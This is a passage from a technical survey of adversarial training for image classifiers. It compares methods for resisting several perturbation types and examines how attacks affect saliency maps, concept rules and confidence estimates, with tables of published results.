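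A weak search for adversarial examples can also make a network look more robust than it is. DINOv2, a large vision transformer that learned from unlabelled images, had the highest average on the benchmark, at 27.7%, without adversarial training. It also kept 15.3% accuracy under an ℓ∞ PGD attack at 4/255. The two Auto-PGD attacks from AutoAttack lowered that figure to 0.0%, but lowered the ℓ∞-trained ResNet-50's accuracy only from 38.9% to 33.8%. Since all the attacks in the benchmark use PGD, DINOv2's average may be too high as well.

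Average accuracy over eight attacks measures how well a model does against an attacker who picks one of them at random. A real attacker could pick the most effective one, or try all eight on each image. The ℓ2-trained ResNet-50 averages 13.9% accuracy but gets only 0.3% against the kaleidoscope attack, so its accuracy against an attacker who can choose among the eight is at most 0.3%.

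## Training against several kinds of attack at once

If a network resists mainly the attacks it was trained on, an obvious remedy is to train it on more kinds of attack. The usual measure of success is union accuracy, the share of test images that the network classifies correctly under every attack in a stated list.

### The worst attack or the average

*Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations* (Tramèr and Boneh, 2019) proposed two ways to extend PGD training to several kinds of attack. Both run every attack on each training image. The "max" method then trains only on the version with the highest loss, while the "avg" method trains on all versions and averages their losses.

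Suppose a two-class network has a loss of 1.0 on an image under an ℓ∞ attack and 0.6 under an ℓ1 attack. The max recipe gives the ℓ∞ version all the weight in the next update, and the avg recipe gives each version half. Now suppose that training could lead to either of two networks:

| Network | Loss under ℓ∞ | Loss under ℓ1 | Average | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 1.00 |
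| A | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| B | 1.00 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 1.00 |

The avg recipe favors B, although the ℓ∞ attack still succeeds against it. The max recipe favors A, which resists both attacks because both its losses are below log 2. The max recipe therefore fits the goal of high union accuracy better, but the model learns nothing from the ℓ1 version of an image when the ℓ∞ version has the higher loss.

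With either recipe, computing time grows in proportion to the number of attacks, and each attack has to be strong. Ordinary PGD is slow in the ℓ1 norm because the steepest step changes only one pixel value. Tramèr and Boneh wrote an attack that changes many values at once, typically the few per cent with the largest gradients.

### A task where the two kinds of robustness conflict

Tramèr and Boneh also proved that on some tasks no classifier can resist two kinds of attack at once. In their example, the label $y$ is $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability. The input has one strong feature, $x_0$, which equals $y$ with probability $p_0$ and $-y$ otherwise. It also has $d$ weak features, each normally distributed with mean $y\eta$ and standard deviation 1, where $\eta$ is a constant divided by $\sqrt{d}$.

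With 10,000 weak features and η = 0.02, each of them is barely better than a coin toss. But their sum has mean $200y$ and standard deviation 100, so its sign matches the label 97.7% of the time. An ℓ∞ attack with a budget of 2η = 0.04 can shift every weak feature enough to make the sum look like the other class, but it hardly changes the strong feature. An ℓ1 attack with a budget of 2 can flip the strong feature, but it can shift the sum by only 2. With $p_0$ = 0.95, three simple classifiers have these accuracies:

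| Classifier | Clean | ℓ∞ attack, 0.04 | ℓ1 attack, 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sign of the strong feature | 95% | 95% | 0% |
| Sign of the sum of weak features | 97.7% | 2.3% | 97.6% |
| Always "positive" | 50% | 50% | 50% |

In each row, the two robust accuracies add up to at most 100%. By the theorem, this holds for every classifier, so the average error under the two attacks is at least 1/2.

The proof pairs inputs that an attacker can make indistinguishable, as in the striped example for TRADES. The ℓ∞ attack can reverse the weak features of a positive input, so that its strong feature looks positive and its weak features look negative. The ℓ1 attack can flip the strong feature of a negative input, and the result follows exactly the same distribution. Any answer that is right for one group is therefore wrong for the other.

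Let $p$ be the share of these inputs that a classifier labels "positive", and let $q$ be the share it labels "positive" in the mirror-image case, where the strong feature looks negative and the weak ones positive. The accuracies under these two attacks are

$$\tfrac{1}{2}(1 + p - q) \quad\text{and}\quad \tfrac{1}{2}(1 + q - p),$$

which add up to 1. The worst attacks within the two budgets are at least as harmful, so the robust accuracies add up to at most 1.

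A second theorem replaces the ℓ1 attack with rotations and shifts. The features form a grid, and the attacker hides the strong feature by moving it to one of $N$ positions (49 for shifts of up to 3 pixels in each direction). The lower bound on the average error approaches 1/2 as $N$ grows.

Real images are far more complicated than this task, and Tramèr and Boneh don't claim that the same conflict must exist in them. They suggest that current networks rely on superficial patterns with similar properties. Experiments are needed to measure how much robustness a network loses by training on several attacks.

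### The measured cost

For MNIST, Tramèr and Boneh used budgets of 0.3 in the ℓ∞ norm, 10 in ℓ1 and 2 in ℓ2. For CIFAR-10, they used 4/255 in ℓ∞ and 2,000/255, or about 7.8, in ℓ1. They tested each network on 1,000 images and used several attacks for each norm, except for ℓ∞ on CIFAR-10, where they used only PGD.

| Dataset | Training | Clean | ℓ∞ | ℓ1 | ℓ2 | Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
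| MNIST | ℓ∞ | 99.1% | 91.1% | 12.1% | 11.3% | 6.8% |
| MNIST | ℓ1 | 98.9% | 0.0% | 78.5% | 50.6% | 0.0% |
| MNIST | ℓ2 | 98.5% | 0.4% | 68.0% | 71.8% | 0.4% |
| MNIST | All three, avg | 97.3% | 76.7% | 53.9% | 58.3% | 49.9% |
| MNIST | All three, max | 97.2% | 71.7% | 62.6% | 56.0% | 52.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ∞ | 92.0% | 71.0% | 16.4% | – | 16.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ1 | 90.8% | 53.4% | 66.2% | – | 53.1% |
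| CIFAR-10 | Both, avg | 91.1% | 64.1% | 60.8% | – | 59.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | Both, max | 91.2% | 65.7% | 62.5% | – | 61.1% |

Joint training gives the highest union accuracy on both datasets, but the resulting networks are less accurate against each attack than a network trained on that attack alone. A network that matched all of these single-attack networks could reach a union accuracy of up to 71.8% on MNIST and 66.2% on CIFAR-10. The max recipe falls short of this by 19 points on MNIST and 5 on CIFAR-10.

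Gradient masking explains part of the large loss on MNIST. The ℓ∞-trained network kept 78.1% accuracy under ℓ2 PGD, more than the network trained on exactly that attack, but only 14.0% under an attack that uses no gradients. It had learned thresholds that hide the gradients PGD needs. The jointly trained networks also learned thresholds, and the one trained with the max recipe kept 75.7% under ℓ2 PGD but 59.7% under the gradient-free attack. So joint training can lead to gradient masking, as TRADES sometimes does.

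The CIFAR-10 networks trained on both attacks reached 100% accuracy on the training images. Tramèr and Boneh suggest that the networks may have memorised more because they couldn't learn features that resist both attacks.

An attacker can also combine attacks, for example by using half of the ℓ∞ budget and half of the allowed rotation on the same image. Against a linear classifier, mixing two norm-bounded attacks is no more harmful than using the stronger one alone, because the harm is a weighted average of what each could do by itself. Mixing noise with rotations and shifts, however, can be much more harmful than using either alone. On MNIST, the network trained on both with the max recipe kept 83.8% accuracy when the attacker had to choose one, but 62.6% when the attacker could mix them. On CIFAR-10, the figures were 65.7% and 56.0%. A network with high union accuracy may therefore still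 be vulnerable to combinations of the same attacks.

### One attack that moves between norms

The max and avg recipes search each norm's perturbation set separately. In *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models*, Maini, Wong and Kolter replace the separate searches with a single one, multi steepest descent (MSD). Each step works as follows:

1. From the current altered image, take one step for each norm, in the direction that raises the loss fastest under that norm.
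2. Project each result back onto that norm's perturbation set.
3. Keep the result with the highest loss, and start the next step from there.

The search can switch from one norm to another at any step, and it always ends inside at least one of the sets. These are the results on CIFAR-10 with budgets of 0.03 in ℓ∞, 0.5 in ℓ2 and 12 in ℓ1:

| Training | Clean | ℓ∞ | ℓ2 | ℓ1 | Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
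| ℓ∞ | 83.3% | 50.7% | 57.3% | 16.0% | 15.6% |
| ℓ2 | 90.2% | 28.3% | 61.6% | 46.6% | 27.5% |
| Max | 81.0% | 44.9% | 61.7% | 39.4% | 34.9% |
| Avg | 84.6% | 42.5% | 65.0% | 54.0% | 40.6% |
| MSD | 81.1% | 48.0% | 64.3% | 53.0% | 47.0% |

Compared with ℓ∞ training, MSD triples union accuracy but lowers accuracy by 2.7 points under ℓ∞ attacks and by 2.2 points on clean images. It does better under ℓ2 attacks than the ℓ2-trained network, so joint training doesn't always reduce robustness to every attack. Nearly every image classified correctly under the ℓ∞ attack is also classified correctly under the other two.

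On MNIST, MSD reached a union accuracy of 58.4%, compared with 42.1% for max and 34.9% for avg. The two older recipes, max and avg, therefore rank in opposite order on the two datasets. They were also hard to tune. Max exceeded 40% in only a tenth of the settings tried, while MSD exceeded 50% in about 40% of them. But Tramèr and Boneh measured 52.4% for max with the same budgets and network design, so part of MSD's lead may come from differences in tuning and testing.

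Later work still reports conflicts between attacks. *Stabilizing Multi-Attack Adversarial Training via Bandit Optimization* (2025) considers 21 attacks. The researchers took an ℓ∞-robust CIFAR-10 network, trained it for three more epochs on one attack at a time, and measured the change in accuracy under the others. Training on norm-bounded attacks improved robustness to most semantic attacks, which change properties such as colour instead of adding noise, but training on most semantic attacks tended to reduce robustness to norm-bounded ones. *Benign Overfitting in Adversarial Training for Vision Transformers* (2026) also finds lower robust accuracy under multi-norm attacks, although more training data still helps.

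*S2O* (2026) adds a penalty based on the network's weight statistics to an existing multi-norm method, and reports the best union accuracy so far on CIFAR-10 for two sets of budgets. Such claims are hard to compare because papers use different budgets and sometimes different measures. *Generalist++* (2025), for example, uses "union" to mean the average accuracy under ℓ∞ and ℓ2 attacks. A network with 50% accuracy under one and 30% under the other would score 40% on that measure, but its union accuracy in the usual sense would be at most 30%.

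### One network for many budgets

The same problem arises within a single norm, since a network trained at one budget is rarely the best at another. Hou and Liu compared methods across budgets by averaging each ResNet-18 network's accuracy on CIFAR-10 over clean images and four ℓ∞ budgets from 1/255 to 8/255. The average was 67.6% for TRADES, 68.2% for MART and 69.8% for PGD training at 8/255. PGD training with a randomly drawn budget reached 71.2%.

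Their own method, the Threat Conditional Network, takes the budget as a second input. A small added network turns ε into a scale $\Gamma(\epsilon)$ and a shift $B(\epsilon)$ for each channel of an intermediate layer, whose output $F(x)$ becomes

$$(1 + \Gamma(\epsilon)) \odot F(x) + B(\epsilon).$$

The symbol ⊙ means multiplying each channel by its own scale. During training, the method draws a budget at random, with extra weight on zero, and runs PGD at that budget. The additions increase the parameter count by only 4.6%.

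The network averages 74.7% when its setting matches the attacker's budget. Hou and Liu write that it matches or beats the best specialist at every budget under all three attacks they tried, but their AutoAttack results contradict this:

| Budget | Specialist, PGD | Conditional, PGD | Specialist, AutoAttack | Conditional, AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 86.80% | 87.46% | 83.65% | 84.25% |
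| 2/255 | 79.28% | 80.49% | 75.03% | 73.92% |
| 4/255 | 65.51% | 66.36% | 56.07% | 54.66% |
| 8/255 | 43.10% | 45.16% | 31.29% | 25.28% |

At 8/255, the conditional network scores 2 points higher than the specialist under PGD but 6 points lower under AutoAttack. With WRN-28-10, it scores 13 points lower, at 24.47% against 37.51%. The averages above all come from PGD, so they probably overstate the method's advantage.

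The method also has to be set for a particular budget, and a defender doesn't know which budget an attacker will use. When the ResNet-18 version is set for clean images, it keeps only 11.7% accuracy under PGD at 8/255. Fixing the setting at 8/255 avoids this drop and still gives an average accuracy of 73.1%, with 87.4% on clean images. Hou and Liu also report gains at budgets left out of training (3, 5, 6 and 7/255), but these all lie within the range that training covered, so the results don't show that the protection extends past 8/255.

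### A distance closer to human vision

Listing norms and budgets is an indirect way to describe what a defender usually wants, which is robustness to any change a person wouldn't notice. Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi (2020), in *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness*, train against an approximation of that set. They measure the difference between two images with LPIPS (Learned Perceptual Image Patch Similarity), which compares how a neural network responds to them. The network processes both images, and LPIPS collects the signals from its layers, rescales them and joins them into one long vector $\phi(x)$ for each image. The distance is

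$$d(x_1, x_2) = \lVert \phi(x_1) - \phi(x_2) \rVert_2.$$

Shifting an image by one pixel can move it far outside an ℓ∞ budget but only a small LPIPS distance. To check whether LPIPS matches human perception, Laidlaw and colleagues showed online workers an original image and an attacked version for one second each and asked whether they were the same. Across seven kinds of attack at three strengths, average LPIPS distance correlated strongly with how often people noticed a difference (r = 0.94).

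Perceptual adversarial training (PAT) has the same min-max form as PGD training, with a limit on $d$ in place of a norm. Projecting onto this set is difficult, so the attack instead maximises

$$\max_{i \ne y}\big(z_i(\tilde{x}) - z_y(\tilde{x})\big) - \lambda \max\big(0,\, d(\tilde{x}, x) - \epsilon\big),$$

where $z_i$ is the network's raw score for class $i$. The first term rewards a wrong answer, and the second penalises any distance beyond ε. LPIPS can use either the classifier that is being trained or a separate network, AlexNet.

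These are the results for ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10. The budgets are 8/255 for ℓ∞ and 1 for ℓ2, and the last column shows a strong attack limited by LPIPS distance:

| Training | Clean | ℓ∞ | ℓ2 | Warp | Recolour | Union of four | LPIPS attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, ℓ∞ | 86.8% | 49.0% | 19.2% | 4.8% | 54.5% | 1.0% | 0.0% |
| TRADES, ℓ∞ | 84.9% | 52.5% | 23.3% | 9.2% | 60.6% | 4.6% | 0.0% |
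| All four, avg | 86.8% | 39.9% | 39.6% | 20.3% | 64.8% | 14.7% | 1.1% |
| All four, max | 84.0% | 25.7% | 30.5% | 40.0% | 63.8% | 21.4% | 1.1% |
| PAT, own network | 82.4% | 30.2% | 34.9% | 46.4% | 71.0% | 21.9% | 2.1% |
| PAT, AlexNet | 71.6% | 28.7% | 33.3% | 64.5% | 67.5% | 27.8% | 9.8% |

Perceptual adversarial training (PAT) matched or beat the union accuracy of the max recipe, which trains on the strongest of the four attacks for each image. Union accuracy is the share of images a model classifies correctly under every attack. PAT trained on none of the four attacks and took a quarter of the training time. The version that uses AlexNet to measure perceptual distance scored 24 points lower than TRADES under ℓ∞ attacks and 13 points lower on clean images. On a 100-class subset of ImageNet, PAT's best union accuracy over five attacks was 32.5%, compared with 12.3% for ℓ2 training and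 0.5% for ℓ∞ training.

The network had not been trained on the four attacks, but its training had covered most of the changes they make to images. Laidlaw and colleagues found that nearly all images vulnerable to ℓ2 or warping attacks were also vulnerable to the LPIPS attack. PAT therefore works mainly by enlarging the perturbation set, which someone still has to choose before training. A visible sticker can lie outside this set even if it leaves the image's true class unchanged. Protection is also weak within the set, where the LPIPS attack lowered the best accuracy to 9.8% on CIFAR-10 and 2.4% on the ImageNet subset.

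### Adding attacks after deployment

Dai, Cianfarani and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training*, assume that any list of attacks will turn out to be incomplete. In their setting, a defender deploys a network, learns of a new attack and has a fixed grace period to adapt. The worst loss over all known attacks must stay within a loose limit during that period and a stricter one afterwards.

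Retraining from scratch on the full list of attacks takes too long, so a defender can fine-tune the existing network instead, for example for 10 epochs after an initial 100. Fine-tuning only on the new attack makes the network lose some of its robustness to the old ones. Continuing to train on the old attacks reduces this loss. One way to do so is to use one attack per batch and choose attacks with higher training losses more often.

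Dai and colleagues add a penalty on how far an attack can move the network's raw scores $h(x)$:

$$\max_{x' \in C(x)} \lVert h(x') - h(x) \rVert_2,$$

where $C(x)$ is the attack's perturbation set. This resembles the TRADES penalty, with a Euclidean distance between scores in place of the KL divergence between probabilities. They prove that the difference between a network's losses under two attacks is at most a constant times the sum of the largest score changes the attacks can cause, averaged over the images, plus a term that shrinks as the number of images grows. If neither attack can move the scores far, the network must handle both about equally well.

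In one sequence of ℓ2, warping and recolouring attacks, the penalty raised union accuracy by 5.48%. During initial training, the penalty could be computed with random noise instead of an attack, which took less compute, but fine-tuning still required an attack.

The bound depends on how much both attacks change the network's scores, but before deployment the defender can measure and reduce only the changes caused by known attacks. A very different attack may still change the scores a lot. Until the defender discovers it and finishes updating the network, the network has only the protection that carries over from its earlier training.

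## Tests of explanations, confidence and concepts

All the tests so far count correct labels. But someone using a classifier to read medical scans may also look at which pixels it relied on and how confident it was. None of the three standard losses has a term for either, so researchers have to measure separately how much an attack changes those pixels and that confidence.

### Keeping the label and changing the explanation

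The simplest saliency map scores each input value by the gradient $\phi(x) = \nabla_x f_c(x)$, where $f_c(x)$ is the probability of the predicted class $c$. Ghorbani and colleagues, whose work *Explanation-Guided Adversarial Training for Robust and Interpretable Models* cites, showed that an attacker can distort such a map without changing the prediction. Tang, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Defense Against Explanation Manipulation*, write the attack as

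$$\max_{x'} \; d\big(\phi(x'), \phi(x)\big) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \lVert x' - x \rVert \le \varepsilon_1, \;\; |f_c(x') - f_c(x)| \le \varepsilon_2.$$

The function $d$ measures the attacker's success, for example as the share of the map's total that falls on a chosen patch. The first limit is the usual perturbation budget, and the second keeps the output nearly constant.

The attack is possible because a function can stay almost level while its slope changes a lot. Suppose that near some image the output is

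$$f(x_1, x_2) = 0.5\,x_1 + 0.001 \sin(1000\,x_2)$$

plus a constant. At $x_2 = 0$ the gradient is (0.5, 1), so the map ranks the second input as more important. Moving $x_2$ by 0.0016, a twentieth of 8/255, changes the gradient to (0.5, 0), and the second input drops out of the map. The output has moved by only 0.001. At a probability of 0.9, the KL penalty in TRADES for such a change is below 0.00001, so training has almost no reason to remove the ripple.

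In general, a small change $\Delta x$ alters the map by about $H \Delta x$, where $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the output. Adversarial training limits how far the output can move across the perturbation set, which limits the average slope but not the slope at each point. (In networks with ReLU units the second derivatives are zero almost everywhere, so researchers usually replace these units with softplus, a smooth approximation, before running the attack.)

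A loss on the outputs alone can still make maps steadier if it is applied at suitable points. Tang and colleagues' method, ATEX, fine-tunes a network by moving an image a short way along the direction of its map, then at right angles to it, and training the network to give the same output before and after the second step. The output then varies mainly in one direction, so the map's direction stays roughly fixed. At a budget of 0.08 on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small greyscale pictures of clothes, the rank correlation between the original and manipulated maps was 0.69 with ATEX and 0.54 with softplus units alone. Tang and colleagues tested only this dataset and MNIST.

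### Sparser maps

Adversarial training does change saliency maps. Chalasani, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Concise Explanations of Neural Networks using Adversarial Training*, studied how many inputs a map depends on and how steady it is. Their maps use integrated gradients, which add up the gradient along a straight line from a baseline $u$, such as a black image, to the input:

$$\text{IG}_i(x, u) = (x_i - u_i) \int_0^1 \partial_i F\big(u + \alpha(x - u)\big)\, d\alpha.$$

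For a model with one layer, each entry is proportional to $(x_i - u_i)\,w_i$, so an input with zero weight gets a score of zero. Adversarial training pushes small weights in that direction. Let $a_i$ be the average of $y x_i$, which measures how strongly input $i$ is associated with the label once the inputs are centred. If input $i$ is independent of the others given the label, the average update under ℓ∞ training satisfies

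$$\operatorname{sign}(w_i)\,\mathbb{E}[\Delta w_i] \le \overline{g'}\,\big(\operatorname{sign}(w_i)\,a_i - \varepsilon\big),$$

where $\overline{g'}$ is the average slope of the loss and is never negative. With a budget of 0.1, an input of strength 0.05 has its weight pushed towards zero, while one of strength 0.3 can keep a large weight.

Chalasani and colleagues also prove that, for one-layer models, the worst-case loss equals the ordinary loss plus the largest total attribution between the clean and attacked inputs. In the earlier example with weights (2, −1), a budget of 0.1 raised the loss from 0.371 to 0.474. Integrated gradients attribute 0.069 of that 0.103 rise to the first input and 0.034 to the second. Minimising the worst-case loss therefore limits these attributions, which Chalasani and colleagues use as a stand-in for changes in the map.

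On deep networks they measured only sparsity, using the Gini index. It is 0 when every input has the same score and approaches 1 when a few inputs have nearly all of the total. They compared adversarial training with an ℓ1 penalty on the weights, a standard way to get sparse models:

| Dataset | Gini gain, adversarial | Accuracy lost | Gini gain, ℓ1 penalty | Accuracy lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
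| MNIST | 0.06 | 0.8% | 0.004 | 0.4% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.06 | 4.7% | 0.008 | 3.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.081 | 0.57% | 0.022 | 1.51% |

The CIFAR-10 network was trained with a budget of 1, presumably one pixel level out of 255, so this result may not apply at the usual budget of 8. A sparse map is easier to read but not necessarily harder to manipulate. The stability proof covers one-layer models, whose maps can't change much anyway.

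### Are the two kinds of robustness tied together?

Chen, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Are Classification Robustness and Explanation Robustness Really Strongly Correlated?*, directly attacked the explanation maps of deep networks. Their attack changes one image by up to 8/255 so that its map resembles that of a second image. They measured robustness by the squared distance between the two maps after the attack, where a larger distance means a less successful attack. To keep the number of pairs manageable, they sorted CIFAR-10 images into ten clusters and took 15 from each, which gives 22,350 ordered pairs.

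They trained a small convolutional network with TRADES at several penalty weights. The last column, calculated from their distances, gives the share of the gap between the maps that the attack closed:

| Penalty weight | Robust accuracy | Distance before (×10⁻⁷) | Distance after (×10⁻⁷) | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0% | 10.4 | 6.2 | 40% |
| 0.5 | 23.6% | 16.6 | 10.6 | 36% |
| 2 | 31.8% | 17.3 | 11.0 | 37% |
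| 10 | 34.9% | 18.6 | 11.6 | 38% |

The attack reduced the distance between the explanation maps by almost the same proportion with and without TRADES. Robustness measured by the final distance nearly doubled with TRADES, but the maps were also further apart before the attack. Sparser maps could explain the larger starting distance, because two maps concentrated on different pixels are further apart than two maps with the same totals spread over the whole image.

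Chen and colleagues then added a term to PGD training that either penalises or rewards changes in the map under random noise. These are the results for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10:

| Training | Clean | Robust | Distance before (×10⁻⁷) | Distance after (×10⁻⁷) | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD training | 67.2% | 29.1% | 32.0 | 21.9 | 32% |
| With penalty on map changes | 66.7% | 29.7% | 12.0 | 8.0 | 33% |
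| With reward for map changes | 39.2% | 29.3% | 70.2 | 36.3 | 48% |

The final distance varies by a factor of more than four, while robust accuracy stays within a point. Chen and colleagues conclude that the two kinds of robustness are not strongly linked. Oddly, though, the network rewarded for unstable maps has the most robust explanations by their measure. They attribute the differences mainly to the starting distance. That network is the easiest to manipulate when measured by the share of the gap closed, as one would expect.

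Both measures support the paper's main point that robust accuracy is a poor predictor of how stable a network's explanations are. The networks were trained for only 25 epochs and reached about 30% robust accuracy, so the pattern might differ in stronger networks.

### Training on the explanation as well

If a prediction-only loss doesn't protect the map, a trainer can add the map to the loss. *Explanation-Guided Adversarial Training for Robust and Interpretable Models*, from March 2026, does this with a method called EGAT. Its maps come from Grad-CAM, which uses gradients to weight the outputs of a convolutional layer and adds them up into a heat map. EGAT adds three terms to ordinary cross-entropy:

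- The adversarial term is the KL divergence between the outputs on the clean and attacked images, as in TRADES, plus the distance between their two maps.
- The guidance term compares the map with a mask of the regions that ought to matter.
- The mixing term blends two images of the same class. It asks for the right label and a map close to the blend of the two original maps, and it also penalises large map values.

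Drawing masks by hand takes a lot of work, so EGAT uses the greyscale version of the image as the mask. This often picks out the edges of objects, but it can also emphasize the wrong region. For a dark animal against a bright sky, for example, the mask gives more weight to the sky than to the animal.

The researchers trained ResNet-50 networks on two collections. VLCS has about 25,000 photographs of five kinds of object from four sources, and Terra Incognita has about 11,000 pictures from wildlife cameras at four locations. They report these accuracies, with attacks by 10-step PGD at a budget of 0.02:

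| Dataset | Ordinary, clean | EGAT, clean | Ordinary, attacked | Best other method, attacked | EGAT, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caltech101 (VLCS) | 98.7% | 99.7% | 38.5% | 77.4% | 98.2% |
| LabelMe (VLCS) | 76.2% | 78.7% | 4.2% | 7.3% | 55.7% |
| Location 38 | 86.0% | 85.2% | 9.8% | 41.9% | 54.5% |
| Location 46 | 79.1% | 78.7% | 3.6% | 3.8% | 42.4% |

These gains are the researchers' own claims. The comparison is easy because none of the six rival methods is PGD training, TRADES or MART. EGAT contains the TRADES penalty, so much of its advantage may come from that penalty rather than from the explanations.

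The evidence on explanation quality is mixed. One test removes the most salient regions and measures how far the probability of the true class falls. A large fall suggests that the saliency map found regions the network uses. At Location 100, the probability fell 86 points with EGAT and 55 with ordinary training. A second test keeps only the salient regions, so a small fall is better. EGAT did worse on this test at the same location, with a fall of 51 points against 26 for ordinary training. Neither test measures whether an attacker can change the map.

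### Concepts and the rules that connect them

Saliency maps highlight pixels, but people usually explain a classification with concepts, such as a stop sign being red and octagonal. In *Attack logics, not outputs*, Dankworth, Mächtle and colleagues (2026) attack rules that connect concepts to labels. An ordinary network has no output for "octagonal", so they add one by training a linear classifier on the activations of one hidden layer, using images labelled for that concept. The network's own weights stay fixed.

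To attack a rule with gradients, researchers give it a truth value between 0 and 1. In one common version, if A and B have truth values $a$ and $b$, then "A and B" has the value $a \times b$, and "if A then B" has the value $1 - a(1 - b)$. Suppose the network rates an image 0.9 for "red", 0.8 for "octagonal" and 0.95 for "stop sign". "Red and octagonal" then has the value $0.9 \times 0.8 = 0.72$, and the rule "if red and octagonal, then stop sign" has the value $1 - 0.72 \times 0.05 \approx 0.96$. If a small change to the image lowers the "stop sign" value to 0.1 and leaves the others alone, the rule's truth value falls to about 0.35. PGD can search for such changes by lowering the truth value instead of raising the loss.

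Protecting the label is enough to satisfy that rule. An attack on an image of a stop sign has to remove the label "stop sign", so a network can't break the rule on that image if the label it assigns never changes within the budget. Dankworth and colleagues prove that adding conditions of this kind never enlarges the set of outputs that count as a successful attack.

An attacker can break the rule "if not octagonal, then not a stop sign" by making the octagon disappear from the network's internal signals while the label stays "stop sign". A test of robust accuracy counts this image as a success, even though the label no longer agrees with those signals. The result of checking the rule also depends on the added concept classifier, which an attack may fool without changing anything the network uses for its decision.

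Dankworth and colleagues also retrained networks on images found this way. They report that, in experiments on images and computer code, the networks gained about as much robustness as they do from training on ordinary attacks, and relied less on misleading shortcuts.

A concept bottleneck model first predicts a list of concepts, then computes the class from that list alone. Sridhar (2026), in *When Interpretability Becomes a Liability*, trained such a model on 15 bird species with 312 concepts, such as beak shape and wing pattern. The last stage is linear, so a formula gives the smallest change to the concept values that lets class $t$ overtake the true class $y$. The length of this change is the difference between the two classes' scores divided by $\lVert w_t - w_y \rVert_2$, where $w_t$ and $w_y$ are the classes' weights.

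The typical change had a length of 0.46, about the same as moving one concept halfway from absent to present. This attack changes the concept values directly. An attacker who can change only the image must still find a pixel change that produces those values, and Sridhar's theory gives only a minimum size for that change. The result therefore shows that the layer is sensitive, but doesn't prove that a small change to the image can exploit it.

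Sridhar also proposes a defence that reportedly raises the length to more than 4,200 with a 2.2% loss in accuracy. That length can't be right as stated, because each concept value lies between 0 and 1, so no two lists of 312 values are more than 17.7 apart. If the nearest other class were 4,200 away, every possible list would get the same label, and the model couldn't tell the species apart.

### Confidence under attack

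A network is more useful if its uncertainty is high when it is wrong. In selective classification, the system rejects inputs for which the network's uncertainty exceeds a threshold and passes them to a person or a fallback procedure. Sournac, Ben Jmaa and Braeckeveldt compared adversarial training methods by this standard in *Robustness Meets Uncertainty* (July 2026), using the same networks, data and training time for each. Their benchmark includes PGD training and TRADES but not MART.

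Their main score, the AUGRC, is the average share of all inputs that the system accepts and gets wrong as the threshold varies. Lower is better. It combines two things: how often the network is wrong, and how well its confidence ranks right predictions above wrong ones. If $e$ is the error rate and $r$ is the probability that a randomly chosen right prediction is more confident than a randomly chosen wrong one, then

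$$\text{AUGRC} = \frac{e^2}{2} + e(1 - e)(1 - r).$$

The table gives their CIFAR-10 results for WRN-34-10 with basic data augmentation. The ranking columns contain $r$, calculated from the published averages with this formula. AWP is the weight perturbation method described earlier, and EV-AT is the researchers' own method.

| Training | Clean accuracy | AUGRC | Ranking | AutoAttack accuracy | AUGRC | Ranking |
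|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD training | 85.1% | 2.79 | 87% | 51.6% | 12.32 | 98% |
| TRADES | 84.5% | 3.83 | 80% | 52.9% | 12.82 | 93% |
| TRADES with AWP | 84.9% | 3.58 | 81% | 55.9% | 11.26 | 94% |
| EV-AT | 88.2% | 2.20 | 86% | 55.4% | 10.70 | 97% |

TRADES has higher robust accuracy than PGD training, but its confidence scores separate errors from correct predictions less well, on both clean and attacked images. This supports the researchers' conclusion that gains in robust accuracy don't reliably improve confidence estimates. TRADES may do worse because its penalty lowers the network's confidence on clean images it classifies correctly, bringing that confidence closer to the level it has on errors.

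The rankings are higher under attack, probably because the network had high confidence on most of the images it still classifies correctly after AutoAttack. But it misclassifies nearly half of the attacked images, so the rankings are still hard to use in practice. In tests with AugMix, another augmentation method, a user who wanted at most 5% errors among the accepted predictions could accept only 26% of attacked images with TRADES and AWP, and 23% and 18% with two newer methods.

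In evidential adversarial training (EV-AT), the network outputs an amount of evidence for each class, adds 1 to each amount and divides by the total to get probabilities. Evidence of (7, 0, 0) gives (0.8, 0.1, 0.1), and no evidence gives equal probabilities. Training combines a loss on clean images with a penalty on how far an attack can shift the logarithms of these amounts, much as TRADES penalises shifts in the probabilities. Uncertainty is the entropy of the probabilities, which is highest when they are equal.

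Sournac and colleagues report that EV-AT has the best average accuracy and AUGRC. In their table, though, it ranks its errors about as well as plain PGD training does, so its lower AUGRC comes from making fewer errors. EV-AT also uses AWP. Without AWP, its AUGRC with AugMix, averaged over clean and attacked images, was 8.21, slightly worse than the 7.93 of plain PGD training, so the evidential loss alone doesn't explain the improvement.

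### The region around a wrong prediction

Another measure of confidence is the distance from an input to the decision boundary, meaning the smallest change that alters the prediction. Adversarial training increases this distance, so it might be expected to help detect errors. Yan and Weng (2025), in *RAT*, found that it doesn't. They trained ResNet-18 networks and estimated the median distance on unattacked images, in the ℓ∞ norm:

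| Training | Right predictions | Wrong predictions | Ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.00089 | 0.00017 | 82.9% |
| Adversarial | 0.00334 | 0.00049 | 82.5% |

Adversarial training made right predictions 3.7 times as far from the boundary and wrong ones 2.9 times as far. The order of the distances, which a detector of wrong predictions depends on, hardly changed. The training budget was only 0.001, about a thirtieth of the usual 8/255, so the effect could differ at the usual budget. Yan and Weng propose training on harmful changes to the images the network gets right and helpful changes to the ones it gets wrong. This leaves the wrong predictions closer to the boundary, which makes them easier to detect.

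Wrong predictions were much closer to the boundary than right ones under both kinds of training. Wrong predictions that an attacker creates can also be easy to change. In one experiment, an attack fooled a TRADES network on 2,908 of the 8,492 images it had classified correctly. (The figure of 8,492 matches the 84.92% clean accuracy of the wide CIFAR-10 network in the TRADES paper.) A second attack then moved each of the 2,908 images away from its wrong label, and 1,928 (66%) returned to the right class.

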